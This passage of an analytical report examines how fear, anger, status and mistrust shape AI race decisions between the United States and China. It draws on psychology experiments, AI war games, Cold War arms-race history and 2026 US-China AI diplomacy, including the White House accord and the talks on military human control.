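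Lee's encouraging result may not carry over well to AI either. He gave policymakers established expert findings, but experts on AI disagree about how dangerous it is. Legislators who want to hear that the risk is negligible, or that it is enormous, can find a distinguished researcher who thinks so. Lee's result is more relevant to narrower claims that most experts accept, such as that a particular model helped testers break into a computer system.

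Overconfidence seems likely to be at least as large a problem with AI as with the topics Friedman asked about. An official who misjudges NATO's spending can look up the answer, but one who is wrong about how China would respond to an agreement in 2030 may not find out for years. Friedman notes that his results may not apply to officials in countries such as China, which don't send people to these colleges. An AI agreement between the United States and China would depend just as much on Chinese officials' judgement.

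## Experiments and war games on fear, status and rivalry

Officials deciding on an AI agreement may be afraid of AI, feel fear or anger toward the other side, or worry about losing face. Experiments suggest that such feelings change how dangerous people think the world is. Their effects on people's choices are weaker and harder to predict.

### Fear, anger and judgements of risk

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that fear and anger have opposite effects on judgement, although both are unpleasant. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and outside one's control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control. In their experiments, fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those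 of happy people than to those of fearful people.

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other colleagues tested this on a representative sample of 973 Americans, making some more afraid and others angrier. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised people's estimates of the risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the reverse. Fearful people also leaned towards conciliation and angry people towards vengeful policies, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) adds that this difference remained after the researchers allowed for political leanings.

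Both groups overestimated the danger. On average, people gave themselves a 20 per cent chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year, which would have meant more than 50 million victims. They put the risk to the average American at 48 per cent. In a representative sample those two averages should match, so people evidently thought they were safer than the average American. Anger lowered the estimates, which made them more accurate only because people were overestimating the danger. If people had been underestimating it, anger would have made their estimates less accurate.

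Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) returned to the question a year later in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*. Fear again raised people's risk estimates and anger lowered them, even for risks that had already passed. People's estimates had changed over the year, but they didn't recognise this. Similarly, an official who backed a policy while frightened may not remember, once calm, how much the fear affected her.

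The 2001 results have held up only in part. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the original four studies, which compare people by how fearful or angry they generally are, with 780 Americans. More fearful people were less optimistic about their futures (a correlation of −0.39). But fear was almost unrelated (−0.03) to whether people chose to save some victims of a pandemic for certain or to gamble on saving all of them.

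The results for anger were less clear. Angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall, and anger predicted greater optimism only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for fear and happiness. The adjustment is reasonable, because angry people also tend to be fearful. But even with it, angrier people were more pessimistic about bad events in particular. This is a problem for applying the theory to AI, where the relevant events are catastrophes and attacks. It also seems to conflict with the terrorism experiment, in which anger lowered estimates of a terrible event. Perhaps an angry temperament affects optimism differently from a burst of anger. Lu and colleagues can't tell, because they did not repeat the fourth study, in which Lerner and Keltner had induced the emotions.

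*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people. More fearful people took fewer risks and judged risks to be greater, with an average correlation of 0.22, so fear accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between people. In experiments that induced fear, the average correlation was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation. Individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in four of them fear went with significantly more risk taking.

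Two other findings in this analysis don't fit a simple account. Experiments that frightened people more did not change their behaviour more. Frightened people also differed less, on average, from angry people (0.13) than from calm people (0.25), although this could be due to chance. If anger has the opposite effect to fear, they should have differed more from angry people.

Fear may also affect decisions differently when the risk comes from another person. In a 2012 study by Tamar Kugler, Terry Connolly and Lisa Ordóñez, participants could guarantee themselves some money only by refusing to cooperate with someone else. Frightened participants were more willing than angry ones to risk cooperating. This offers little encouragement for AI agreements, because the participants were not afraid of their partner, while an official who fears AI or China is afraid of what she is deciding about. Wake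 and colleagues likewise included only studies in which the fear was unrelated to the decision.

### Fear of AI and fear of a rival

Even if experiments reliably showed that fear makes people cautious, that would not be enough to predict which AI policy a frightened official will choose. In the earlier racing game, fear of the technology favours pacing, while fear of the rival favours racing.

Research on terrorism suggests that believing in a threat and feeling afraid of it can also have opposite effects. For *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies* (2005), Huddy, Feldman and colleagues surveyed Americans after the September 11 attacks. People who thought another attack was likely supported military action more, while people who felt anxious supported it less. An official who calmly believes China is dangerous might therefore be more hawkish than one who feels anxious about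 it. Huddy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which leaders under threat became more rigid and took an increasingly negative view of the enemy.

Anger may explain some of what people call fear of a rival. Bradshaw and Kenski (2019), in *Social Identity and Group Emotion*, gave a national sample news stories that emphasized terrorist threats to varying degrees. The more threatening stories seemed to increase support for antiterrorism policies by making people angry as Americans. Fear felt on the group's behalf did not explain the increase. Because the stories were assigned at random but the emotions were not, anger may have accompanied hawkish opinions without causing them. In other experiments, Americans who watched real CNN clips presenting relations with China as a contest only one side could win became angrier and less trusting, and wanted a tougher policy.

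If American officials mainly fear a Chinese lead in AI, inspections that rule one out should make them more willing to accept limits. Inspections would do less to persuade officials who are angry about stolen technology or past broken promises.

There is much less evidence about AI itself. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. This suggests the public worries more about the technology than about falling behind. But the options didn't mention China, and respondents would not be held responsible if the United States fell behind.

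Researchers could separate fear of AI from fear of a rival by giving some officials a realistic account of an AI accident, others an account of a Chinese breakthrough, and a third group neither. They could then ask all three groups whether they support limits that bind only American companies, and whether they support limits that bind both the United States and China and that each country can verify. Fear of AI should increase support for both kinds of limit. Fear of a rival should reduce support for limits on American companies alone, but it might increase support for verifiable limits on both countries.

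### Offers from an adversary

People tend to think less of a proposal if an adversary makes it, a habit psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for both superpowers to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. They described the same plan to everyone but varied who had supposedly proposed it.

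| Supposed author of the plan | Share who thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Ifat Maoz and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed Palestinians had written it.

Some suspicion of an adversary's offer is reasonable. Gorbachev was unlikely to propose a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union, and he knew more than a Californian passer-by about which Soviet weapons mattered. Suppose half of all possible AI agreements are fair and half contain a hidden advantage for China, and China is twice as likely to propose an agreement with the hidden advantage as a fair one. A Chinese proposal then has a two in three chance of containing that advantage. But an official who can read the terms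 and have experts check them should rely less on who wrote them. An advantage for China also doesn't necessarily mean a loss for the United States, since both would gain from avoiding a disaster.

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon included reactive devaluation in a list of biases that psychologists had documented, and concluded that these biases consistently favoured hawks. People attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its character, but their own to circumstances. They overestimate their chances of winning. They also gamble to avoid a certain loss, which can keep a country fighting a war it is losing. Kahneman and Renshon argued that leaders find hawks' advice more persuasive than it deserves to be, not that hawks are always wrong.

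The main weakness of this argument is that its conclusion depends on which biases are listed. A preference for the status quo can keep a country out of a war, and wishful thinking about an enemy's intentions favours doves. Dominic Johnson argues in *Strategic Instincts* (2020) that some hawkish biases are also useful. His examples include Neville Chamberlain, who might have resisted Hitler earlier if he had been quicker to put Hitler's conduct down to character. Some biases, such as a dislike of losses, could also favour either side in AI policy. A company that has fallen behind may gamble on skipping safety work to avoid a certain defeat, while a company that is ahead could welcome an agreement that preserved its lead.

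Advisers may not correct these biases. Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne (2022) tested reactive devaluation and two other supposedly hawkish biases, and found no significant difference between individuals and groups, whether the groups had a leader or decided as equals. In another of Kertzer's experiments, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less in response to new information. If real committees behave this way, a Chinese concession on AI might have less effect on a group of American officials than on any of them alone. However, the participants were not officials and had no experience of working together.

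### Taking the other side's perspective

Many scholars hope that leaders who see a dispute through the other side's eyes will avoid the security dilemma. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, this hope influenced the foreign policy of the last two Democratic US administrations. An American official who imagined how export controls on AI chips look from Beijing might realise that China could be speeding up its own programme out of fear.

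Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) tested the idea with surveys of the public in China and the United States. They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both countries but concluded that scholars had overstated the benefits of perspective-taking, which can backfire when people feel the other side threatens their identity or goals.

This may be because people can imagine another point of view only with the beliefs they already have. An American who thinks that China wants to dominate the world will imagine a Chinese leader planning to do so and become more alarmed. Perspective-taking helps if it makes people more accurate, but scholars can rarely check this, since a government's real intentions are often unclear even decades later. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, Abbe (2026) also warns that treating perspective-taking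 and empathy as remedies carries risks. She recommends learning more about how the other side tends to reason, so that officials at least have more than their own assumptions to work from.

Understanding is also not enough when initial trust is low. In laboratory games where players could reassure each other by making sacrifices, they cooperated less often than a model of rational players predicted. Whether reassurance worked depended heavily on how much the players trusted each other at the start.

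### Status and failing commitments

Worry about status can make people stay with a failing plan. Renshon (2015) tested this in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* with ordinary people and with political and military leaders attending a course at Harvard. He led some participants to worry about losing status, then asked participants to decide whether to keep investing in something that was going badly. Those worried about their status were more inclined to keep investing. The effect was much weaker among people who felt powerful.

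The study is unusual because it tested real leaders, and its result is consistent with Sheffer and colleagues' finding that politicians are especially reluctant to abandon a project they have already paid for. But the sample was small because leaders are hard to recruit, and studies that use brief prompts to induce a state of mind have replicated inconsistently. The losses were also trivial compared with those in an AI race.

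If the result does carry over, the danger is greatest when a company or state is losing its position. A company that has just lost its lead, and whose chief executive has promised investors that it will win, would find it hardest to drop an unsafe design. Concern for status could also favour restraint, since a government might stay with a treaty it had championed or want the credit for proposing one. Renshon's experiment is about giving up something already begun, so it applies more to a race under way than to the decision to start one.

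An outsider would find it hard to tell this from sensible persistence. Allies and investors rely on a leader's reputation for keeping commitments, so she may be pursuing her considered aims when she protects it. Concern for status distorts her decisions only if she gives up more for her standing than it is worth to her, or if it leads her to misjudge the plan's chances of success.

### War games about AI

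Unlike surveys, war games can at least roughly reproduce how rivals react to each other's moves. The best-known one about AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. They choose which technologies to develop and how much to spend on safety, and they can spy on one another or negotiate. Players have come from government, industry and research.

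*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024), draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games. AI races recurred across the games and made the simulated world less stable. International agreements also recurred but were often fragile. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. These are patterns the facilitators noticed rather than counts of races or agreements, and facilitators who worry about AI races may remember the races best.

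Even if all 43 games had ended in a race, that would not show whether the players' psychology caused it. The designers decide how much a lead is worth and how likely an unsafe system is to cause a disaster. Calm, unbiased players will race if the rules reward racing, and frightened players may still cooperate if the rules reward restraint. People also play for only a few hours with nothing real at stake, and some may race because it is more fun. The games are probably more useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked, such as stealing a rival's model, than for estimating how likely a race is.

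Researchers can learn more about psychology from a game if they change one thing and keep the rest the same. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023) did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study of a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's control of its nuclear forces. Some learned that their own nuclear controls might be vulnerable to such a weapon.

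The vulnerable teams showed no tendency to strike first before they lost the ability to, which is evidence against the idea that fear of a rival leads directly to attack. The teams with the weapon were more dangerous, because they were overconfident that it would work and fought more aggressively. Vulnerability did lead some teams to hand launch decisions to lower commanders or machines, which would make an accidental launch more likely. In an AI race, the corresponding worries would be a leader too sure of its advantage and a laggard that gives its systems more freedom in order to keep up. But a nuclear first strike is an extreme step, and fear may be much more likely to produce a milder one, such as cutting a month from safety testing.

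The same method would work for AI. In a game like Intelligence Rising, researchers could tell half the teams that their rival was three months ahead and the other half that it was three months behind, with all teams playing under the same rules. They could then test for misperception by giving every team the true figures and seeing whether the frightened teams slowed down.

### Whether fear helps

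Some people who worry about AI think that officials are not afraid enough. Fear directs attention to danger, and someone who feels nothing about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may not act on it. The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on the terrorism studies, writes that emotions can support thinking as well as confound it, and that they reflect beliefs as well as affect them. An official may be afraid because she has understood the evidence correctly, in which case calming her down would remove a useful signal.

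But fear draws attention towards threats. Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson (2014) made some Americans anxious about immigration and let them choose what to read. Anxious people were more likely to read, remember and agree with threatening information. This can help people notice a danger they had overlooked, but it makes the size of that danger hard to judge. Someone frightened by an AI model's failure on one safety test will probably look for other failures, and may never read about the tests that the model passed.

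*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fear helps only when people believe they can do something about the threat. It draws on communication researcher Kim Witte's theory that people facing a serious threat deal with the danger if they see an effective response, and otherwise manage their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the threat. Officials who are told that AI could kill everyone, and who don't believe any law would help, may therefore put off the decision or settle for a symbolic measure. The essay suggests that this also explains the appeal of a worldwide moratorium, since it is the only immediate response that seems strong enough to meet the threat.

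The essay supports this with examples from American regulation. Congress regulated railways and nuclear power, although few members understood the engineering, because the harms were visible and there were obvious places to apply the rules. It regulated internet platforms and financial derivatives much less, and their harms were diffuse and slow to appear. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that such harms attract less political pressure and give lobbyists more room. Nobody measured how frightened legislators were in either case.

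Experiments on frightening messages support only part of the theory. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 248 samples, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who received one would have scored higher than about 61 per cent of those who did not. Messages worked better when they also told people they could protect themselves. But the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, which counts against the claim that fear without a solution leads people to turn away.

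However, most of these messages concerned health and asked for something people could do alone, such as getting a vaccine. A legislator can't stop an AI race alone, so has more reason to feel helpless. Changing an individual's behaviour is also a different aim from helping an official choose between policies. A frightening message about smoking succeeds if people smoke less, but one about AI could frighten legislators into passing a bad law.

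The essay recommends keeping fear in proportion to the danger and giving officials credible ways to respond, such as clear thresholds for regulation and permanent bodies of experts. This seems more sensible than trying to remove fear. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* reports that the link between fear and risk taking depends on how much psychological distance people put between themselves and what frightens them. An official could use this distance to stay calm, but it would presumably weaken justified caution as well as unjustified caution. AI catastrophe already feels remote to many people, so making it feel more remote could leave them less cautious than the evidence warrants.

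## Past arms races and present AI diplomacy

Experiments can't reproduce a decision that takes years and might end in war, so people who debate AI rivalry often look to the history of nuclear and biological weapons. Declassified records sometimes show both what a government believed about its rival and what the rival was really doing.

### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Physicists who had fled to Britain and America knew how good their former colleagues were, and many assumed that Germany was ahead.

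This belief was reasonable at first. The historian Mark Walker found that German and Allied scientists had got about equally far by the winter of 1941–42. The German army then decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists spent the rest of the war on a reactor that never sustained a chain reaction. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project.

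Germany kept its atomic research secret, so American officials had little way of knowing that they were racing alone. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale programme, but the Americans wanted firmer proof. That November, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon.

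The project continued anyway. Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that they would not have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds. He later wrote that the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

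By then the policy no longer depended on Germany. Two months before the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" after so much spending. Secrecy best explains why the fear of Germany lasted so long. The war with Japan and the money already spent best explain why the work continued after that fear ended. Rotblat's account suggests that some scientists also found reasons to finish what they had started. But even an unbiased president would probably have finished the bomb while at war with Japan.

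German physicists made the opposite mistake and assumed that nobody could be ahead of them. The British secretly recorded ten of them in captivity at Farm Hall, a country house, and the transcripts, released in 1992, show that Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The physicists' pride in their standing probably made a race seem less urgent, although such pride is usually blamed for speeding up arms races.

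### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many such missiles the Soviet Union would build. Their estimates of Soviet launchers fell sharply over the next four years:

| Estimate | Soviet launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958, for 1961 or 1962 at the latest | perhaps 500 |
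| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 |
| June 1961, Air Force intelligence | about 120 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy intelligence | a few |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| True number in 1961 | about 4 |

The 1958 figure was an estimate of what Soviet industry could produce if its leaders gave missiles a high priority. They didn't, because the first missile was cumbersome and they preferred to wait for a better one. But Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He had the motive Fearon describes for misrepresenting his strength, and the boast was hard to check.

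Some evidence against the missile gap was available early. American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and the photographs did not show missiles deployed in large numbers. If the planes had covered a fifth of the possible base sites, the chance of missing all of 25 randomly scattered bases would have been 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. With three bases, it would have been 51 per cent. Finding none would then have been strong evidence that the force was small. But analysts did not know where the bases were likely to be or how well the Soviets might have hidden them, so they could not settle the question until satellites photographed far more of the country.

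The agencies had to guess because of secrecy, but secrecy doesn't explain why Air Force officers guessed about 120 when Army and Navy officers with access to much the same photographs guessed a few. The Air Force stood to get most of the new American missiles, so the pattern fits either motivated reasoning or deliberate exaggeration, and the estimates alone aren't enough to tell which. Party politics added to the error. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, while President Eisenhower, who doubted that it existed, wouldn't reveal the secret photographs that supported him.

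Events after September 1961 are more direct evidence of whether misperception was the bottleneck. The Kennedy administration then knew that the United States was far ahead, but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Correcting the false belief did not stop the build-up it had helped to start, just as the Strasbourg papers had not stopped the Manhattan Project. The correction may even have increased the danger. In October 1961 a Pentagon official publicly described American superiority, and some historians think this disclosure contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

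### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A government that suspects its rival of cheating is sometimes right. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, banned developing or stockpiling these weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders expanded theirs, much of it within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The standard history, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a secret enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people.

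One warning sign came in April 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, thought for years that the Soviet explanation was plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city to map where the victims had been, and they found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. President Yeltsin had by then admitted that the military was to blame.

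The mistake in this case was trusting too much, or at least underestimating the size of the programme, which Western governments began to grasp only when a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Secrecy again explains most of the mistake, because laboratories that grow anthrax for vaccines look much like those that grow it for weapons, and nobody had a right to inspect them. Meselson may have wanted the treaty to succeed, but he also had a respectable scientific argument, and he gathered the evidence that proved him wrong.

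American officials' suspicions were less reliable than this one success suggests. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, partly on the evidence of yellow spots on leaves. Meselson and other scientists examined such spots and found that they were bee droppings.

The Soviets wrongly suspected the United States of breaking the same treaty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme until he toured their old sites in December 1991. Soviet biologists also stood to gain from that belief, because weapons work brought money to a science that the state had long neglected. An official today who expects China to break an AI agreement can cite the Soviet programme as a precedent, and a Chinese official who wants to break the agreement first can use the same precedent as an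 excuse.

### The hotline and the test ban

Rivals can also reach agreements while they still fear each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which was a teleprinter link. The agreement routed the cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader.

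In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban Missile Crisis had shaken both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the public was worried about radioactive fallout. But the governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so the crisis can't be the whole explanation.

The treaty's terms mattered at least as much as the mood. The two sides had failed to agree on a ban on all tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They solved this by banning all tests except underground ones. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's borders, so neither had to trust the other. Neither country gave up much, and both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

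Both leaders wanted a limit because they feared the weapons, and they chose one they could accept while still fearing their rival. The agreement therefore didn't depend on anyone overcoming a bias.

### How far these cases can be trusted

Knowing how events turned out makes it hard to judge the decisions of people who didn't know. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told the outcome thought it had been more predictable than the others did. Readers who know that Germany had no atomic bomb also tend to think that the physicists of 1941 should have guessed this. But even if those physicists had put the chance of a German bomb at only 20 per cent, starting their own bomb project could still have been the right decision.

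Famous cases are also a biased sample. The missile gap, for example, is well known because the estimate was so bad. Suppose a government assesses 100 possible threats and gets 10 of them wrong. A historian who writes about five of the worst mistakes may describe each one accurately and still lead readers to think that such assessments usually fail.

Historians can establish missile numbers more easily than motives. They know Khrushchev's boasts were bluffs because they can compare them with Soviet records, but they still dispute whether Kennedy believed in the missile gap throughout his campaign. No archives on AI have been opened, and most of the evidence about what governments want is what officials choose to say in public.

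### What each government says about a race

American officials say openly that they are in a race. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the US and China should reduce shared risks but "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Ten days later, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

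Chinese officials talk more about cooperation. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) says cooperation should come first and competition should stay within limits. It accuses the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. But China's 2017 AI plan set the competitive goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

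Independent evidence supports part of the American account. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap is small enough to worry American companies. The heads of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have also said they are aiming for artificial general intelligence or beyond.

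The Chinese government's aims are less clear. As The Wire China pointed out, its policies have mostly concerned spreading AI through the economy rather than reaching superintelligence first. Its behaviour over chips fits either aim. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence. A government that thought it was in a sprint might buy every good chip it could get. But Bessent also said that China wanted to build its own chips, as a government would if it expected a long race and didn't trust its supplier.

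Bessent also thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. American officials say they are ahead and must stay there, so they are not repeating the mistake of the missile gap, when their predecessors thought they were losing. More accurate information about China would do little to change this policy, because an official can want to keep a lead of any size. If American officials are mistaken, it is more likely about what China would do with a lead, or about how dangerous the technology is to whoever builds it first.

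### The American refusal to slow down

When the heads of several AI companies called for slower AI development in September 2026, President Trump refused to help slow it. He hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reported in its headline that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two days later, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

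Both leaders took the positions one would expect from their countries' places in the race. The leading country loses more from a limit, which gives the other time to catch up. Xi may sincerely worry about AI, and Trump may sincerely fear a Chinese lead, but each could have said the same things without those feelings.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the one-page accord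 as an apparent move away from that approach.

The companies promised four layers of oversight. They would monitor their models during training and deployment, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring worked, hire outside auditors to check it again, and have an independent committee of the board read the results and make sure problems were fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

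The promises have since become somewhat more definite. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

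The accord could reduce the effect of motivated reasoning inside a company if auditors find faults that the company had explained away. But it does nothing about the race, because a company could keep every promise and still release models as fast as it can build them. A company that decided to slow down would also have no assurance that the others would too. The accord may be so light because of fear of China, the companies' commercial interests or Trump's general dislike of regulation, any of which would be enough to explain it.

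### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi apparently had little to announce on AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's official account explicitly mentioned their technology competition. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis adds that the summit's new Board of Trade seemed to be meant for "non-sensitive goods", which left out AI and advanced chips.

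By September this had changed. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during a round of trade talks in the United States. This was the first AI dialogue within those talks, though diplomats from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024. At the end of Xi's visit, the governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

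The American and Chinese official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. But the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence", yet China kept using "AI". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

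The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Chinese account of the meeting, described in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, still included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

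On the American side, Bessent then said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions autonomously. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details. That same week, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may see no conflict between making a deal with one rival and opposing rules for everyone, or he may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

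Neither announcement has much substance yet. The military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding mainly extends that idea to other major operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

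Monitoring the agreement would be difficult even with goodwill. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can measure, but an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. The agreement looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the test ban in how hard it would be to monitor.

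The incident channel could be useful for the same reason as the hotline. If an AI system made in one country attacks computers in the other, a quick message might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The hotline agreement specified details such as the cables, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert. A government would also have to admit that one of its own systems had gone wrong, which the Soviet government did not do after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, when it blamed contaminated meat.

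UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that both sides had confirmed the exchange due by November for the 27th of that month and were preparing it within the trade talks. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month. Public reports leave it unclear whether the exchange took place. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said he expected the countries to compare methods of testing models before release, so officials' plans and outside experts' proposals overlap at least partly.

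Placing AI within the trade talks helps because Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, already meet regularly, and each has other things to offer. But a quarrel over chips or minerals could also end the talks about AI safety, even if neither side had misjudged the other's intentions about AI. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month.

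## Trials of debiasing, and procedures that limit the effect of bias

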